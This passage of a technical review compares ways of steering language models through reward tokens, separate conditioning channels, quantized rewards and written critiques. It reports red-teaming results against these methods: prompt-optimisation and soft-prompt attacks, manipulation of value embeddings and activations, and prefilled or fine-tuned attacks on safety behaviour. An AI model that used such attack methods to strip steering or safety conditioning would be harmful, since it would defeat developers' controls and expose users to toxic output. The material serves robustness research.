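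Deleting the bad token would not have changed the red-teaming scores, because the researchers had already blocked it during those attacks and the prompts worked without it. Someone with the model's parameters could also search for a replacement embedding. In a network the size of GPT-2 small, an embedding is a list of 768 numbers, and gradient descent could adjust those numbers until the model wrote toxic text.

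### A separate channel for the signal

A reward token is part of the same sequence as the prompt, so the model can give more weight to the prompt and less to the token. *Steerable by Design* tries to prevent this by moving the signal out of the text. Its two Mancelle models, with 3 billion and 412 million parameters, each have a decoder that writes text one token at a time, like an ordinary language model, and an encoder of the same depth and width that processes the conditioning signal. Every layer of the decoder reads the encoder's output through cross-attention, a mechanism that lets one network draw on another's internal states. The encoder receives no input from the decoder, so the text cannot change how the encoder represents a signal.

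The signal describes the content of the next segment and contains no reward. To build it, the researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a language model's internal activations into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. Many features correspond to a recognisable subject or style. The autoencoder had 65,536 features and worked on a layer of Gemma 3, a 4-billion-parameter model from Google. The researchers kept the 16,261 features that another language model judged consistent and meaningful, grouped similar ones together, and selected the groups that best covered the training text. The larger model has 844 of these groups, which the paper calls units.

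For each training segment of about 128 Gemma tokens, the encoder receives a list of units marked as present and a list marked as absent. Each list has at most 48 entries, and the lengths vary at random so that the model does not depend on a fixed number. The decoder trains on two objectives at once:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{LM}} + 0.1\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{feat}}$$

The first term is the usual next-token loss, conditioned on the signal. The second trains the decoder to predict which units will be active in the next segment, so that the model can generate its own signal when nobody is steering it.

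In this last arrangement, text can again influence the signal, because a prompt affects the decoder's prediction of the next units, and that prediction becomes the encoder's next input. Raising the steering strength from 0 to 6 gradually replaces the model's own predictions with a signal for the concept that the user wants, until at 6 the concept alone determines the signal. The researchers ran all the attacks on the larger model at a strength of 6, where the attacker's text had no influence on the signal for the reply. They acknowledge that an attacker might manipulate the self-predicted units, but attacks at full strength cannot test this. Lower settings also steer much less. On a scale from 0 to 2, the average concept score was 1.31 at a strength of 6, 1.00 at 5 and 0.57 at 4, compared with 0.27 without steering.

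### Attacks on the Mancelle models

The researchers steered a model towards a concept, such as terms related to electrical circuits, while it answered an unrelated question. An attacker added text to the question to try to remove the concept from the answer without making the answer less fluent. GPT-5.6 Luna, a language model from OpenAI, scored how strongly each answer expressed the concept. It gave the same score as a human rater 60% of the time, and pairs of human raters agreed 54% of the time. Each attack covered 50 concepts with ten questions per concept.

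The researchers used two black-box attacks, in which the attacker sees only the model's answers. In the first, GEPA, a language model proposed up to eight additions to the question and kept those that worked. In the second, the researchers used reinforcement learning to train a separate attacker model for each concept to write a 64-token addition.

A third attack used a soft prompt, which consists of input vectors that need not match any real words. Gradient descent adjusts the vectors, so the attacker needs the model's parameters. The researchers optimised four vectors on one set of questions and tested them on another.

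They compared the larger Mancelle model with two stronger models of similar size, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and SmolLM3-3B, which received the concept as an instruction in the prompt. They also fine-tuned Pythia-2.8B, an older model whose amount of pretraining is closer to Mancelle's, on the same steered conversations used to fine-tune Mancelle. One version of Pythia received the concept as an instruction, and the other received it as a list of Mancelle's units with their levels. The table gives the concept score before and after each attack.

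| Model and form of the signal | GEPA | Trained attacker | Soft prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mancelle, signal built from examples | 1.33 → 1.23 | 1.38 → 1.33 | 1.30 → 1.06 |
| Mancelle, signal built from a description | 1.16 → 1.02 | 1.18 → 1.16 | 1.21 → 0.97 |
| Qwen, instruction | 1.24 → 0.32 | 1.22 → 0.27 | 1.25 → 0.56 |
| SmolLM3, instruction | 1.22 → 0.24 | 1.20 → 0.35 | 1.22 → 0.41 |
| Fine-tuned Pythia, instruction | 1.66 → 1.41 | 1.65 → 1.14 | 1.66 → 0.56 |
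| Fine-tuned Pythia, list of units | 1.26 → 0.92 | 1.23 → 1.01 | 1.23 → 0.44 |

The black-box attacks lowered the scores of Qwen and SmolLM3 to about the level of an unsteered answer, while Mancelle lost little. Under GEPA, however, the version of Pythia with an instruction still scored higher than Mancelle after the attack (1.41 against 1.23), although it had lost a larger share of its starting score. Mancelle's advantage was clearest against soft prompts, where it kept about 81% of its score and the two fine-tuned versions of Pythia kept 33% and 36%. When the researchers restricted the soft prompts to mixtures of real tokens, Mancelle kept just over 90%.

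The attack worked much better when it could also control vectors added deeper in the network. For every token, Mancelle looks up 14 extra vectors, called value embeddings, and adds them inside every other layer. In the main soft-prompt test, the researchers calculated these from the input vector. When the attack could set them freely, the concept score fell from 1.33 to 0.38. More than a third of the resulting values lay outside the range of any real token, so no one could produce them by typing.

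Another attack subtracted the concept's direction from the model's internal activations. It removed up to 39% of the concept from Mancelle's answers while the answers kept at least 80% of their fluency. It removed only 11% from Qwen's answers when Qwen was given an instruction. A separate channel therefore gives no special protection against an attacker who can edit the activations.

The tests also leave out the case closest to the 2023 study, in which a developer steers a model away from something and an attacker tries to bring it back. *Steerable by Design* tests steering away from concepts, but without an attacker. Reversing the signal for a concept suppressed it effectively, but describing in words what to avoid made the concept more prominent.

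### How much of the gain comes from the channel

Mancelle differs from Qwen and SmolLM3 in many ways, and some of these differences could affect robustness independently of the channel. For example, Qwen and SmolLM3 are better at following instructions, so they will tend to obey when the attacker's addition tells them to avoid the concept, as it often does. Pythia without the steered conversations kept 76% of its small concept score under GEPA, compared with 26% for Qwen, and Pythia's general weakness is a likely reason.

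The fine-tuned versions of Pythia are fairer comparisons because they were trained on the same steered conversations as Mancelle. Their results suggest that this fine-tuning data accounts for much of Mancelle's steering strength and a good part of its resistance to GEPA. It does not account for Mancelle's resistance to soft prompts. The Pythia version with a list of units received the same kind of signal as Mancelle with a description, but through the prompt and only during fine-tuning. It kept 73% of its score under GEPA and 36% under soft prompts, while Mancelle kept 88% and 81%. These gaps of 15 and 45 percentage points combine the effects of the separate channel, pretraining with the signal, and other differences between the models.

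The smaller Mancelle model has more closely matched controls. It uses an earlier set of 2,074 units, and the researchers compared it with an ordinary decoder of 399 million parameters and with one of 286 million that matched Mancelle's decoder. Both controls used the same source text and nearly the same training settings as Mancelle. With a signal built from examples, Mancelle had concept scores of 1.25 to 1.50 after the prompt attacks, while no method on either control scored above 0.93.

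The controls, though, lost about as small a share of their starting scores as Mancelle did. None of their methods started above 0.91, so the comparison shows that Mancelle's steering was stronger but doesn't show that it was harder to remove. The stronger steering also came with a loss of ability. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, Mancelle scored 20.8%, below the 25% expected from guessing, while the larger control scored 30.0%. On HumanEval, Mancelle scored 1.2% and the control scored 10.4%. The loss was smaller at 3 billion parameters, where Mancelle scored 35.0% on MMLU and the fine-tuned Pythia without steered conversations scored 38.6%.

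Neither control was pretrained with the units. Isolating the channel's contribution would require comparing Mancelle with an ordinary decoder pretrained with the same units written into the text as tags and repeated before every segment of the answer. If that decoder withstood the attacks as well as Mancelle did, the robustness would be due to early and repeated tagging, which reward tokens can provide without a second network. The only protection that certainly comes from the channel is that, at full steering strength, a prompt cannot alter the signal the decoder receives for its answer, though it can still affect how much the decoder relies on that signal.

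## Quantized reward tokens in fine-tuning

The 2023 pretraining runs tagged a fixed corpus, so the good token could represent only text that already existed. During fine-tuning, a developer can instead score text the model writes, train the model on that text with reward tokens, and then prompt it with the highest-reward token to generate more. Lu, Welleck and colleagues (2022) introduced this loop in *Quark*, short for "quantized reward konditioning", to remove toxicity, unwanted sentiment and repetition from pretrained models. They class the method as reinforcement learning because the model learns from scores on its own output.

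### How a round works

Quark needs a pretrained model $p_0$, a set of prompts and a reward function $r(x, y)$ that scores a continuation $y$ of a prompt $x$. The procedure makes a copy of the model, $p_\theta$, and adds $K$ reward tokens $r_1, \ldots, r_K$ to its vocabulary. The original model writes one continuation per prompt, and these samples form a data pool with their scores. Each round then has four steps:

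1. Sort the whole pool by reward and divide it into $K$ quantiles of equal size. Every sample gets its quantile's token, from $r_1$ for the worst to $r_K$ for the best.
2. Train the copy on samples from all the quantiles, with the reward token in front of the prompt.
3. Put $r_K$ in front of every prompt and let the copy write a new continuation.
4. Score the new samples and add them to the pool, which also keeps the old ones.

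The training step maximises

$$\frac{1}{K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{1}{|D_k|} \sum_{(x,y) \in D_k} \Big[ \log p_\theta(y \mid r_k, x) - \beta \sum_{j} D_{\text{KL}}\big(p_0(\cdot \mid x, y_{<j}),\, p_\theta(\cdot \mid r_k, x, y_{<j})\big) \Big]$$

Here $D_k$ is the set of samples in quantile $k$ and $|D_k|$ is its size, so every quantile has equal weight. The first term is ordinary next-token training on the continuation. Unlike the pretraining objective, it does not train the model to predict the reward token, which a program always supplies.

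The second term penalises the copy for moving away from the original model. It compares their probabilities for every possible next token, using the divergence in the opposite direction from RLHF's penalty. Suppose the original model gives "idiot" a 20% chance at some position. The divergence is 0.30 if the copy lowers this to 2%, and 1.66 if it lowers it to 0.002%. It grows without limit as the copy's probability approaches zero, whereas the RLHF penalty would reach only 0.22 at this position even if the copy ruled the word out completely. Quark's penalty is still light, because Lu and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.05 for toxicity, which turns 1.66 into 0.08.

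An example with invented scores shows how the quantiles move. It uses $K = 3$ and six prompts, one of which is "The new neighbour". The original model continues this prompt with "waves every morning", which scores 0.88 on a scale where 1 is harmless.

| Quantile | Scores in the first round | Scores in the second round |
|---|---|---|
| $r_3$ (best) | 0.88, 0.93 | 0.93, 0.95, 0.97, 0.98 |
| $r_2$ | 0.62, 0.75 | 0.75, 0.86, 0.88, 0.91 |
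| $r_1$ (worst) | 0.15, 0.40 | 0.15, 0.40, 0.62, 0.70 |

In the first round, the model trains on $r_3$ followed by "The new neighbour waves every morning", and the loss covers only the last three words. The model then writes six new continuations under $r_3$, with scores of 0.70, 0.86, 0.91, 0.95, 0.97 and 0.98. The second round sorts all twelve samples together. The sentence about the neighbour now falls in the middle quantile, so the model trains on it after $r_2$, although its score has not changed. The average score in the top quantile has risen from 0.91 to 0.96.

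### Moving quantiles and fixed thresholds

Unlike the tagged pretraining runs, which use a fixed corpus, Quark draws fresh samples that raise the rewards in its top bin from round to round. Its bins are also relative, whereas the 2023 thresholds stayed the same throughout training.

Relative bins keep the tags informative as the model improves. Under a fixed threshold, a model that has learned to pass 95% of the time gets the same tag on nearly all its new samples, while five quantiles always divide the pool evenly. But the top token does not guarantee any absolute standard, since the best fifth of a toxic pool is still toxic. If the whole pool is clean, even the bottom fifth is harmless, and the tags mostly record noise in the scorer. Sorting also splits samples with the same score arbitrarily across bins, which would happen to all text without personal data if the scorer were a personal-data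 detector.

Because Quark sorts the continuations of all prompts together, its reward tokens partly reflect the prompt. Continuations of a prompt that invites abuse mostly fall in the low quantiles, so the model is trained on few examples with the top token in front of such prompts. Ranking several continuations of the same prompt against one another would avoid this.

Repeated rounds also weaken one of the safety arguments for conditional training. By Bayes' rule, conditioning an ideal model on the best fifth of its output makes any continuation at most five times as likely, assuming that each prompt supplies its share of that fifth. If the new samples are added to the pool and the model is trained again, the limit rises to 15 times in the second round and 35 in the third. Lu and colleagues used sixteen rounds for toxicity, which would raise the limit to about 4,800 times without the KL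 penalty. Strange text that the scorer overrates can therefore become much more common than it could after a single round. The model also learns from its own text, which Korbak and colleagues counted as a risk of RLHF.

### Results on toxicity

For the toxicity experiment, Lu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 large (774 million parameters) on 85,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, with $K = 5$ and rewards from Perspective API. To test the models, they had each one generate 25 continuations for each of 10,000 non-toxic prompts. Maximum toxicity is the highest toxicity score among the 25 continuations, averaged over the prompts. The probability of a toxic output is the share of prompts for which at least one of the 25 was toxic. Perplexity, a measure of fluency, is higher when the text is harder for a larger model, GPT-2 XL, to predict.

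The main baseline for quantized reward tokens was proximal policy optimization (PPO), an algorithm common in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The table also includes further training on non-toxic text alone, which resembles document filtering.

| Model | Maximum toxicity | Probability of a toxic output | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 large | 0.527 | 0.520 | 11.31 |
| Further training on non-toxic text | 0.428 | 0.360 | 31.21 |
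| PPO | 0.218 | 0.044 | 14.27 |
| Quark | 0.196 | 0.035 | 12.47 |

Quark had the lowest toxicity, with little change in fluency. Its lead over PPO was larger on WritingPrompts, a collection of story prompts not used in training, where the probability of a toxic output was 0.018 for Quark, 0.048 for PPO and 0.610 for GPT-2.

The lead over PPO warrants some caution. Lu and colleagues implemented the PPO baseline themselves and give no error bars because they could not do enough repeated runs. Perspective API also provided both the training reward and the evaluation scores.

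Human raters also compared the texts, with three raters for each comparison. On RealToxicityPrompts, Quark and PPO tied, with each rated less toxic 12% of the time, although the paper's prose claims that Quark beat every baseline. On the story prompts, raters judged Quark less toxic than PPO by 15% to 8%. They also judged it less toxic than the original GPT-2 on RealToxicityPrompts, by 21% to 7%. Readers noticed the drop in toxicity, but the evidence that Quark beats PPO is weaker than the automatic scores suggest. Raters found Quark's text more fluent than PPO's, by 28% to 18%.

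### Sentiment and repetition

In the sentiment experiment, Lu and colleagues trained the model to continue negative prompts positively, with a sentiment classifier as the reward. The classifier rated none of GPT-2's continuations positive, compared with 43.1% for PPO and 46.6% for Quark. CTRL, the model with control codes that Keskar and colleagues had trained, reached 18.9%. Even Quark failed more often than it succeeded, so the prompt still had a strong influence despite the reward token. Steering from positive to negative worked better. Only 27.5% of Quark's continuations of positive prompts stayed positive, compared with 32.2% for PPO. Human raters preferred Quark to PPO in both directions.

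Quark had more trouble reducing repetition. Small language models often repeat themselves when they always choose the most likely next token. To discourage this, Lu and colleagues rewarded the share of distinct word sequences, using the smallest version of GPT-2, Wikipedia text and eight quantiles. On a diversity scale from 0 to 1, standard training scored 0.04, Quark 0.35 and unlikelihood training 0.61. Human ratings of overall quality followed the same order, at 1.96, 2.77 and 3.00 out of 5.

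Here, unlikelihood training can penalize exactly the tokens that repeat earlier ones, because a program can identify them, whereas Quark has only one score for the whole text. Unlikelihood training lacked this advantage in the 2023 comparison. Combining the two methods gave a diversity of 0.67 and a quality rating of 3.87, close to the 4.07 that raters gave the original Wikipedia text.

### Which parts of the method matter

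Lu and colleagues removed or changed parts of Quark in the toxicity experiment. The results come from a validation set.

| Source of new samples | Quantiles used in training | Maximum toxicity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model under the top token | all | 0.194 | 12.72 |
| Model under random tokens | all | 0.286 | 12.40 |
| Original model | all | 0.291 | 12.53 |
| Model under the top token | best only | 0.115 | 21.92 |
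| Model without any tokens | best only | 0.263 | 14.19 |

The run that took all its samples from the original model is the closest to tagged training on a fixed corpus. It achieved roughly 70% of the full method's reduction in toxicity, assuming that GPT-2 scores about the same on the validation prompts as on the test prompts. The rest depended on sampling from the model as it improved. Sampling under random tokens was hardly better than sampling from the original model, so it mattered that the new samples were generated under high-reward tokens.

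Training only on the best quantile, which resembles filtering, reduced toxicity further but badly damaged the text. The share of distinct two-word sequences fell from 0.79 to 0.43, and perplexity rose by more than two thirds. Lu and colleagues suspect that the model overfitted to the few samples in that quantile. This supports keeping the worse samples, but for a different reason than Korbak and colleagues gave. The model had generated these samples itself, so it could not learn new facts or vocabulary from them, but they did help to prevent collapse.

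The table reports scores of 0.115 for training on the best quantile with the top token and 0.263 for training on it with no token. This gap is puzzling because a token that never varies carries no information, so the two results should be about the same. The paper does not explain the gap, which is a reason not to rely heavily on any single ablation.

Increasing the number of quantiles, $K$, lowered toxicity but made the language slightly worse. With more quantiles, the top one contains a smaller and better share of the pool, so its token represents a higher standard. More frequent sampling also lowered toxicity and made the text more varied.

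Removing the KL penalty from the objective had little effect, changing maximum toxicity from 0.194 to 0.192 and perplexity from 12.72 to 13.29. Estimating the penalty from only the sampled tokens takes less compute, but it gave worse perplexity than using no penalty. Training on the model's own output, including the poor output, may already keep the model close to where it started. Larger values of $\beta$ made the text more fluent but slightly more toxic.

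Text in every quantile, even the lowest, became less toxic as training continued, so a low token marked less toxic text late in training than at the start. Lu and colleagues suggest erasing the low tokens' embeddings before releasing a model, the same precaution that a commenter later proposed for the bad token.

### Several scores at once

A chat assistant has to satisfy more than one preference, and a single ranking cannot express a request for an answer that is helpful but not funny. *SteerLM* (Dong, Wang and colleagues, 2023) therefore writes several scores from 0 to 9 into the prompt as text, such as "quality:6" and "humor:9". An attribute predictor, trained on human ratings, scores a collection of conversations for seven attributes, and the language model trains on each response conditioned on its scores. The model then generates new responses conditioned on the highest quality score,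 the predictor scores them, and the model trains once more.

Dong and colleagues tested a 43-billion-parameter SteerLM model on 80 prompts, with GPT-4 as the judge. Fine-tuning on human-rated conversations without attribute labels gave 79.7% of ChatGPT-3.5's score. Adding labels to the same conversations raised this to 96.2%, and the complete method reached 104.2%. The final round of sampling added only 0.5 points, much less than sampling contributed in Quark. GPT-4 tends to favour long answers, as they acknowledge, and SteerLM's answers were about 60% longer than ChatGPT-3.5's. Twelve human raters also put SteerLM first, but the confidence intervals overlapped. The jump from 79.7% to 96.2% is more useful than the comparisons with RLHF models because it isolates the effect of the labels, while those comparisons involved different base models and data.

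*Rewards-in-Context* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2024) addressed the conflict between preferences more directly. It normalises the rewards and writes each one into the prompt to one decimal place, without using bins. After training on existing responses, the model is given prompts that request the maximum for all rewards but one, and it trains on its better responses. Users set weights for preferences such as harmlessness and helpfulness, and a formula converts the weights into the rewards to request.

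With the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, this method gave better combinations of two rewards than PPO did, as measured by the reward models. It took 153 GPU hours in total, compared with 1,477 for PPO, which Yang and colleagues describe as about 10% of the compute. However, PPO needs a separate run for each weighting of the rewards, and its total covers five runs of about 295 hours each. For a developer who wants only one fixed balance, the reduction would be about half. The larger reduction applies to developers who want users to choose the balance themselves.

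### Feedback in words

A score of 0.8 does not distinguish a correct but wordy answer from a concise one full of typing errors. *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) replaces the score with a written critique. The model answers a question, another model critiques the answer, and the first model trains to produce that answer given the critique and the question. When someone uses the model, a favourable critique such as "correct and clear" goes in front of the question. In the ideal case, the critique reweights the original model's answers just as a good token would.

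Luo and colleagues began with answers from the untrained model. Then, as in Quark, they had the model write new answers under favourable critiques and trained it on fresh feedback. The model had learned to use the critiques even before these sampling rounds, when it solved 68.5% of the problems in MATH500, a mathematics test, under a favourable critique and 17.1% under a harsh one.

The sampling rounds also made training unstable when the favourable critiques praised brevity, because answers became shorter in each round and the critic praised them for it. Luo and colleagues removed critiques that mentioned length. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, also warns that models trained on critiques may learn to follow even incorrect critiques.

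### Comparisons with PPO, DPO and GRPO

Quark's comparison with PPO used a model that is very small by current standards. In *HelpSteer2*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) at NVIDIA, which also developed SteerLM, compared several methods for fine-tuning a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, using the same reward model throughout. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains on pairs of responses and makes the preferred response more likely relative to the rejected one, without a reinforcement-learning loop. Iterative DPO repeats this with new responses from the model.

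The original SteerLM trains a model on labelled responses but never checks whether the model's answers match the requested scores. To address this, Wang and colleagues developed SteerLM 2.0, which samples ten responses per prompt, uses Bayes' rule to calculate how likely each should be given the requested scores, and trains the model towards those probabilities.

| Method | MT-Bench | Arena Hard | AlpacaEval 2.0 | TruthfulQA |
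|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 7.96 | 39.6 | 32.87 | 0.603 |
| Iterative DPO | 8.09 | 42.5 | 29.17 | 0.633 |
| PPO | 8.13 | 39.9 | 33.17 | 0.563 |
| SteerLM | 8.17 | 39.3 | 31.10 | 0.592 |
| SteerLM 2.0 | 8.28 | 39.1 | 29.93 | 0.591 |

MT-Bench, Arena Hard and AlpacaEval measure how helpful answers are, and TruthfulQA measures correctness. Both versions of SteerLM did better than PPO and DPO on MT-Bench but scored below plain supervised fine-tuning on the other three tests. Wang and colleagues also used MT-Bench to choose which checkpoint of each model to evaluate, so it is the least independent of the four tests. On Arena Hard, the confidence intervals for SteerLM 2.0 and iterative DPO overlap. Conditioning was competitive in this comparison but not clearly better.

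*Towards Aligning Language Models with Textual Feedback* (2024), a paper from outside NVIDIA, reports that its version of SteerLM drifted far from the supervised model and ended with a very large perplexity. The paper's own method, which conditions on written feedback, stayed about as close to the supervised model as DPO did. The SteerLM version was trained differently from the original, so the result shows that SteerLM can be fragile, but not that it usually fails.

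More recently, Luo and colleagues compared their verbal-feedback method with GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that scores several answers to the same question and rewards those above the group's average. They trained the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on mathematics problems. GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, supplied both the critiques for their method and the scores for GRPO. Average accuracy on five mathematics tests was 27.0% before training, 38.4% with GRPO and 38.7% with verbal feedback.

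Verbal feedback and GRPO are effectively tied. Their accuracy differs by 0.3 points, while changing the number of prompts in each sampling round moved the accuracy of verbal feedback by 3.4 points. The comparison also leaves out GRPO's most natural setting. A program can check many mathematical answers exactly, but Luo and colleagues trained GRPO on GPT-5-nano's judgments instead. They did use checked answers in the first stage of verbal feedback, to pick one correct and one incorrect response per problem.

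That first stage, which used conditioning without new samples, reached 28.8%, less than the 30.4% from fine-tuning only on correct answers. Nearly all the improvement came from the sampling rounds, as did a good part of the improvement in Quark.

### Why most post-training uses other methods

Reward tokens and methods derived from them can still match reinforcement learning in some tests, but most of the favourable results come from each method's own developers. The two comparisons at 7 and 70 billion parameters show no consistent advantage for these methods. Luo and colleagues themselves call reinforcement learning on scalar rewards the "prevailing standard" for alignment and reasoning. NVIDIA's 2024 models used SteerLM alongside RLHF and DPO, and *Introspective X Training* applies quality labels in supervised fine-tuning, so the idea is still used in combination with other methods.

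Conditioning's use is probably limited partly because its strongest versions are much less simple. Tagging a fixed set of responses needs only ordinary training, but the strongest versions must also repeatedly generate responses, score them and retrain the model, as PPO and GRPO do. A developer who wants to avoid that loop can use DPO, which needs only pairs of responses for training and no labels when the model is in use.

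Mathematics and programming tasks probably add to this. When a checker only marks answers right or wrong, quantiles can't sort them into more than two groups. Conditioning on a reward token for correct answers also teaches the model little about problems it almost never solves, because it has few correct answers to learn from. Reinforcement learning has the same shortage, but it doesn't train the model to write wrong answers on request.

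Conditioning has a clearer advantage when users need to adjust behaviour after training. A single SteerLM model can be formal or humorous, and Rewards-in-Context lets users change the balance of preferences without retraining. Users can also request harmful text with the same controls. Dong and colleagues suggest letting users change only some attributes unless they can show an acceptable need for the others, while Yang and colleagues recommend additional checks and filters.

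## Tagging sentences compared with tagging documents

Quark and SteerLM label whole responses, which are usually short. Pretraining documents are much longer, so developers must decide how much text each tag should cover. Korbak and colleagues tag every sentence or line of code. They say this worked "substantially better" than the coarser labels of earlier work such as CTRL, but the paper gives no figures for the comparison, and its ablation varies the threshold for the good token instead. Readers therefore cannot tell how large the advantage was or whether it held for all three preferences.

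### One insult among twenty sentences

If a document has nineteen sentences with a toxicity of 0.0005 and one with a toxicity of 0.9, the average is about 0.045, roughly eighty times the 2023 threshold for a good token. A tag based on the average would mark the whole document bad, including the nineteen clean sentences, whereas sentence tags would mark only the toxic sentence bad. Raising the document threshold to 0.05 would mark the whole document good, including the toxic sentence.

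How much information a document tag loses depends on where the bad sentences are. If 2% of all sentences are toxic and they are spread at random across twenty-sentence documents, a third of the documents contain at least one. If all of those documents were tagged as bad, 94% of the sentences in them would still be clean, so the model could learn little from the tag about which sentences are toxic. If the same toxic sentences all came from a few thoroughly toxic documents, document tags and sentence tags would mark the same text. Real text is probably somewhere in between.

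Sentence tags also carry more information than document tags. The documents in the toxicity and personal-data runs averaged about 1,700 tokens, or 85 sentences of twenty tokens each. A single good-or-bad tag carries at most 1 bit about a whole document. Eighty-five sentence tags at 0.29 bits each carry up to 25 bits, though less in practice because neighbouring sentences tend to be alike. GPT-2 small also processes at most 1,024 tokens at once, so a tag at the start of an average document cannot affect its predictions for the last 40% unless the tag is repeated.

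One advantage of document tags is that a user can set one tag for a long text and it describes everything after it, while a sentence tag covers only the next sentence. The 2023 samples were at most 128 tokens, or about six sentences, which is too short to show much of this benefit.

### Unit and method changed together

In the main 2023 comparison, filtering acted on whole documents by their average reward, while conditional training acted on sentences or lines.

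| | Whole documents | Sentences or lines |
|---|---|---|
| Leave bad text out | document filtering | no reported run |
| Tag bad text | no reported figures | conditional training |

The published scores therefore cannot show how much of the difference between filtering and conditional training comes from the tags and how much from the smaller unit.

The smaller unit is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Unlikelihood training and the two regression methods also worked on segments, and document filtering had a better misalignment score than all three on every preference. However, none of the three leaves the bad segments out entirely. Reward-weighted regression with a small $\beta$ would come close, but the toxicity run used a $\beta$ of 1, so insults kept much of their weight.

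### Filtering tokens and filtering documents

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, compared token-level and document-level methods under controlled conditions, though they filtered text instead of tagging it. They wanted models that knew biology but not medicine, as a stand-in for removing dangerous knowledge. They trained a token classifier and a document classifier on the same documents, using the same underlying network. They then filtered out between 3% and 50% of the training tokens with each classifier and trained 521-million-parameter models on the rest. Among models that were equally bad at predicting medical articles, those trained with token filtering were better at predicting biology articles.

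At 1.8 billion parameters, document filtering worsened the model's predictions on medical text about as much as a 30-fold cut in training compute would have. The most effective form of token filtering worsened them as much as a cut of more than 7,000-fold. These figures are based on prediction loss, which Rathi and Radford acknowledge favours a method that intervenes directly on the loss. They therefore also tested their largest models on multiple-choice questions. The token-filtered models did worse than the document-filtered one on two of the three medical tests and about equally well on other subjects.

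One version of token filtering keeps the medical tokens in the text as context but excludes them from the loss. The same method applied to sentences would be the filter with the same ideal target as conditional training. Given Rathi and Radford's result, this sentence filter would probably have been a stronger baseline for conditional training than the document filter was.

Tagging small units may work better for medicine than for toxicity, though. Much medical knowledge depends on particular words and phrases, while an insult can consist entirely of ordinary words. Rathi and Radford similarly argue that a model trained without toxic text will still have seen its words in other contexts.

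### Scoring a sentence without its context

A scorer that scores each sentence separately ignores the surrounding text, which can change what the sentence means. For example, "They got what they deserved" is harmless in a report about a prize but vicious in one about a massacre. Scoring code line by line has the same problem, because whether a line violates a style rule can depend on earlier lines.

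However, the scorer can use more text than the tag covers. Rathi and Radford's token classifier uses the text on both sides of each token, because a word such as "virus" can be a medical or a computing term. A toxicity scorer could likewise use the whole paragraph to rate one sentence.

Smaller units may still be harder to classify. The token classifier reached an F1 score of 0.894 on web pages, compared with 0.941 for the document classifier. F1 combines the share of flagged items that are correct with the share of target items found, and a perfect classifier scores 1. These scores are not strictly comparable, because the reference labels came from features inside a language model for tokens and from another language model's judgements for documents.

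Fine-grained tags do not necessarily require a scorer trained on equally fine-grained labels. Rathi and Radford also trained token classifiers on labels for whole sentences or documents, giving each token the label of the text that contained it. Filtering with these classifiers worked only slightly less well than filtering with the one trained on token labels. A developer might therefore train a sentence scorer on document ratings, although this approach would need separate testing on toxicity.

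### Later sentences without a tag

Frequent tags interrupt the text. One tag per twenty-token sentence takes up about 5% of the sequence, and the model has to handle a tag at every sentence boundary. In *Steerable by Design*, which sends its signals through a separate encoder, shorter segments require more memory and training time.

Sentence-level tags also cause a problem in generation, when the tags stop. In the 2023 prose samples, every sentence after the first lacked the tag that 99% of sentences had in training. At twenty tokens per sentence, the corpus held about 166 million sentences. With tags missing from a random 1% of them, the training data would have contained about 17,000 pairs of consecutive untagged sentences, 170 runs of three and perhaps two runs of four. A six-sentence sample ends with five untagged sentences in a row, a pattern that would almost never have occurred in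 training.

Blocking the tags may also have made the samples shorter. At the end of a typical sentence, the chance that the document stops is about 1 in 85, and the chance that an untagged sentence follows is about 1 in 100. With both tags blocked, an ideal model would therefore stop after slightly more than half of its sentences, and most of its texts would be one or two sentences long. Shorter texts are less likely to contain an insult, so this could have lowered the conditional models' toxicity scores. This calculation assumes average lengths and an ideal model, but anyone could check the real lengths with the released models.

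The training runs on code largely avoided both problems because the model could write a "good" token before each line. The same procedure would work for prose, and a program could delete the tags afterwards.

Other research suggests that models trained with labels do worse when the labels are missing. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) trained models on artificial languages and found that putting labels in front of the text made the models worse at inferring a text's hidden properties from a short context. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* addresses the problem with a cooldown, a final stage of training in which the text has no labels. A cooldown gives the model long stretches of unlabelled text, unlike the 2023 practice of omitting single tags at random.

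### Tags that follow the text

A tag before a segment steers what the model writes next, but *Beyond Safe Data* puts the tag after the segment, which trains the model to rate the text it has just written. The method merges neighbouring sentences into segments of up to about 100 words, and a small safety classifier labels each one "Safe", or "Unsafe" with a category such as violence. An end-of-text token follows each "Unsafe" label, so that the model learns to stop once it has rated its own text unsafe.

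Regular verdicts help when an attack succeeds at first. If an attacker writes the opening words of a harmful answer and makes the model continue, the model can still reach an unsafe verdict at the end of the next segment and stop. A single tag at the front of the document doesn't provide this later check.

*Beyond Safe Data* tested this with models of 1.7 billion parameters. After fine-tuning on harmful examples, the model with regular verdicts complied with 7% of harmful requests. A conventionally pretrained model with ordinary safety training complied with more than 75%, as did the released model from *Safety Pretraining*. The 7% figure applies when the developer controls the fine-tuning service, mixes in a few of the original training examples and starts each answer with the marker that opens a verdict. Without the last two measures, the rate was 79.5%.

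A smaller experiment in the same paper better isolates the effect of the verdicts. Models of 135 million parameters learned about an artificial world in which compounds cause good or bad health outcomes, and they had to refuse requests to cause harm. One model trained on data without harmful instructions, and another trained on the same data with verdicts added. Attacks that supplied the start of the answer succeeded 30.6% of the time against the first model and 7.6% against the second. Both models could answer harmless questions. The verdicts helped, but neither experiment shows whether another segment length would have worked better.

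*Safety Pretraining* inserts warning tokens at random positions, at a rate of 5% of the sequence length. They are about as frequent as sentence tags but have no fixed relation to the sentences. More attacks succeeded at rates of 3% and 10% than at 5%. The paper also says it compares placement strategies, but its ablation section reports only the comparison of rates.

*Beyond Safe Data* argues that random placement is a weakness because a token can come before the harmful passage it is meant to mark, and so cannot serve as a judgment of the text before it. This is plausible, but comparing the two models does not test it, because they differ in pretraining text and fine-tuning as well as label placement.

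### Position and number of levels

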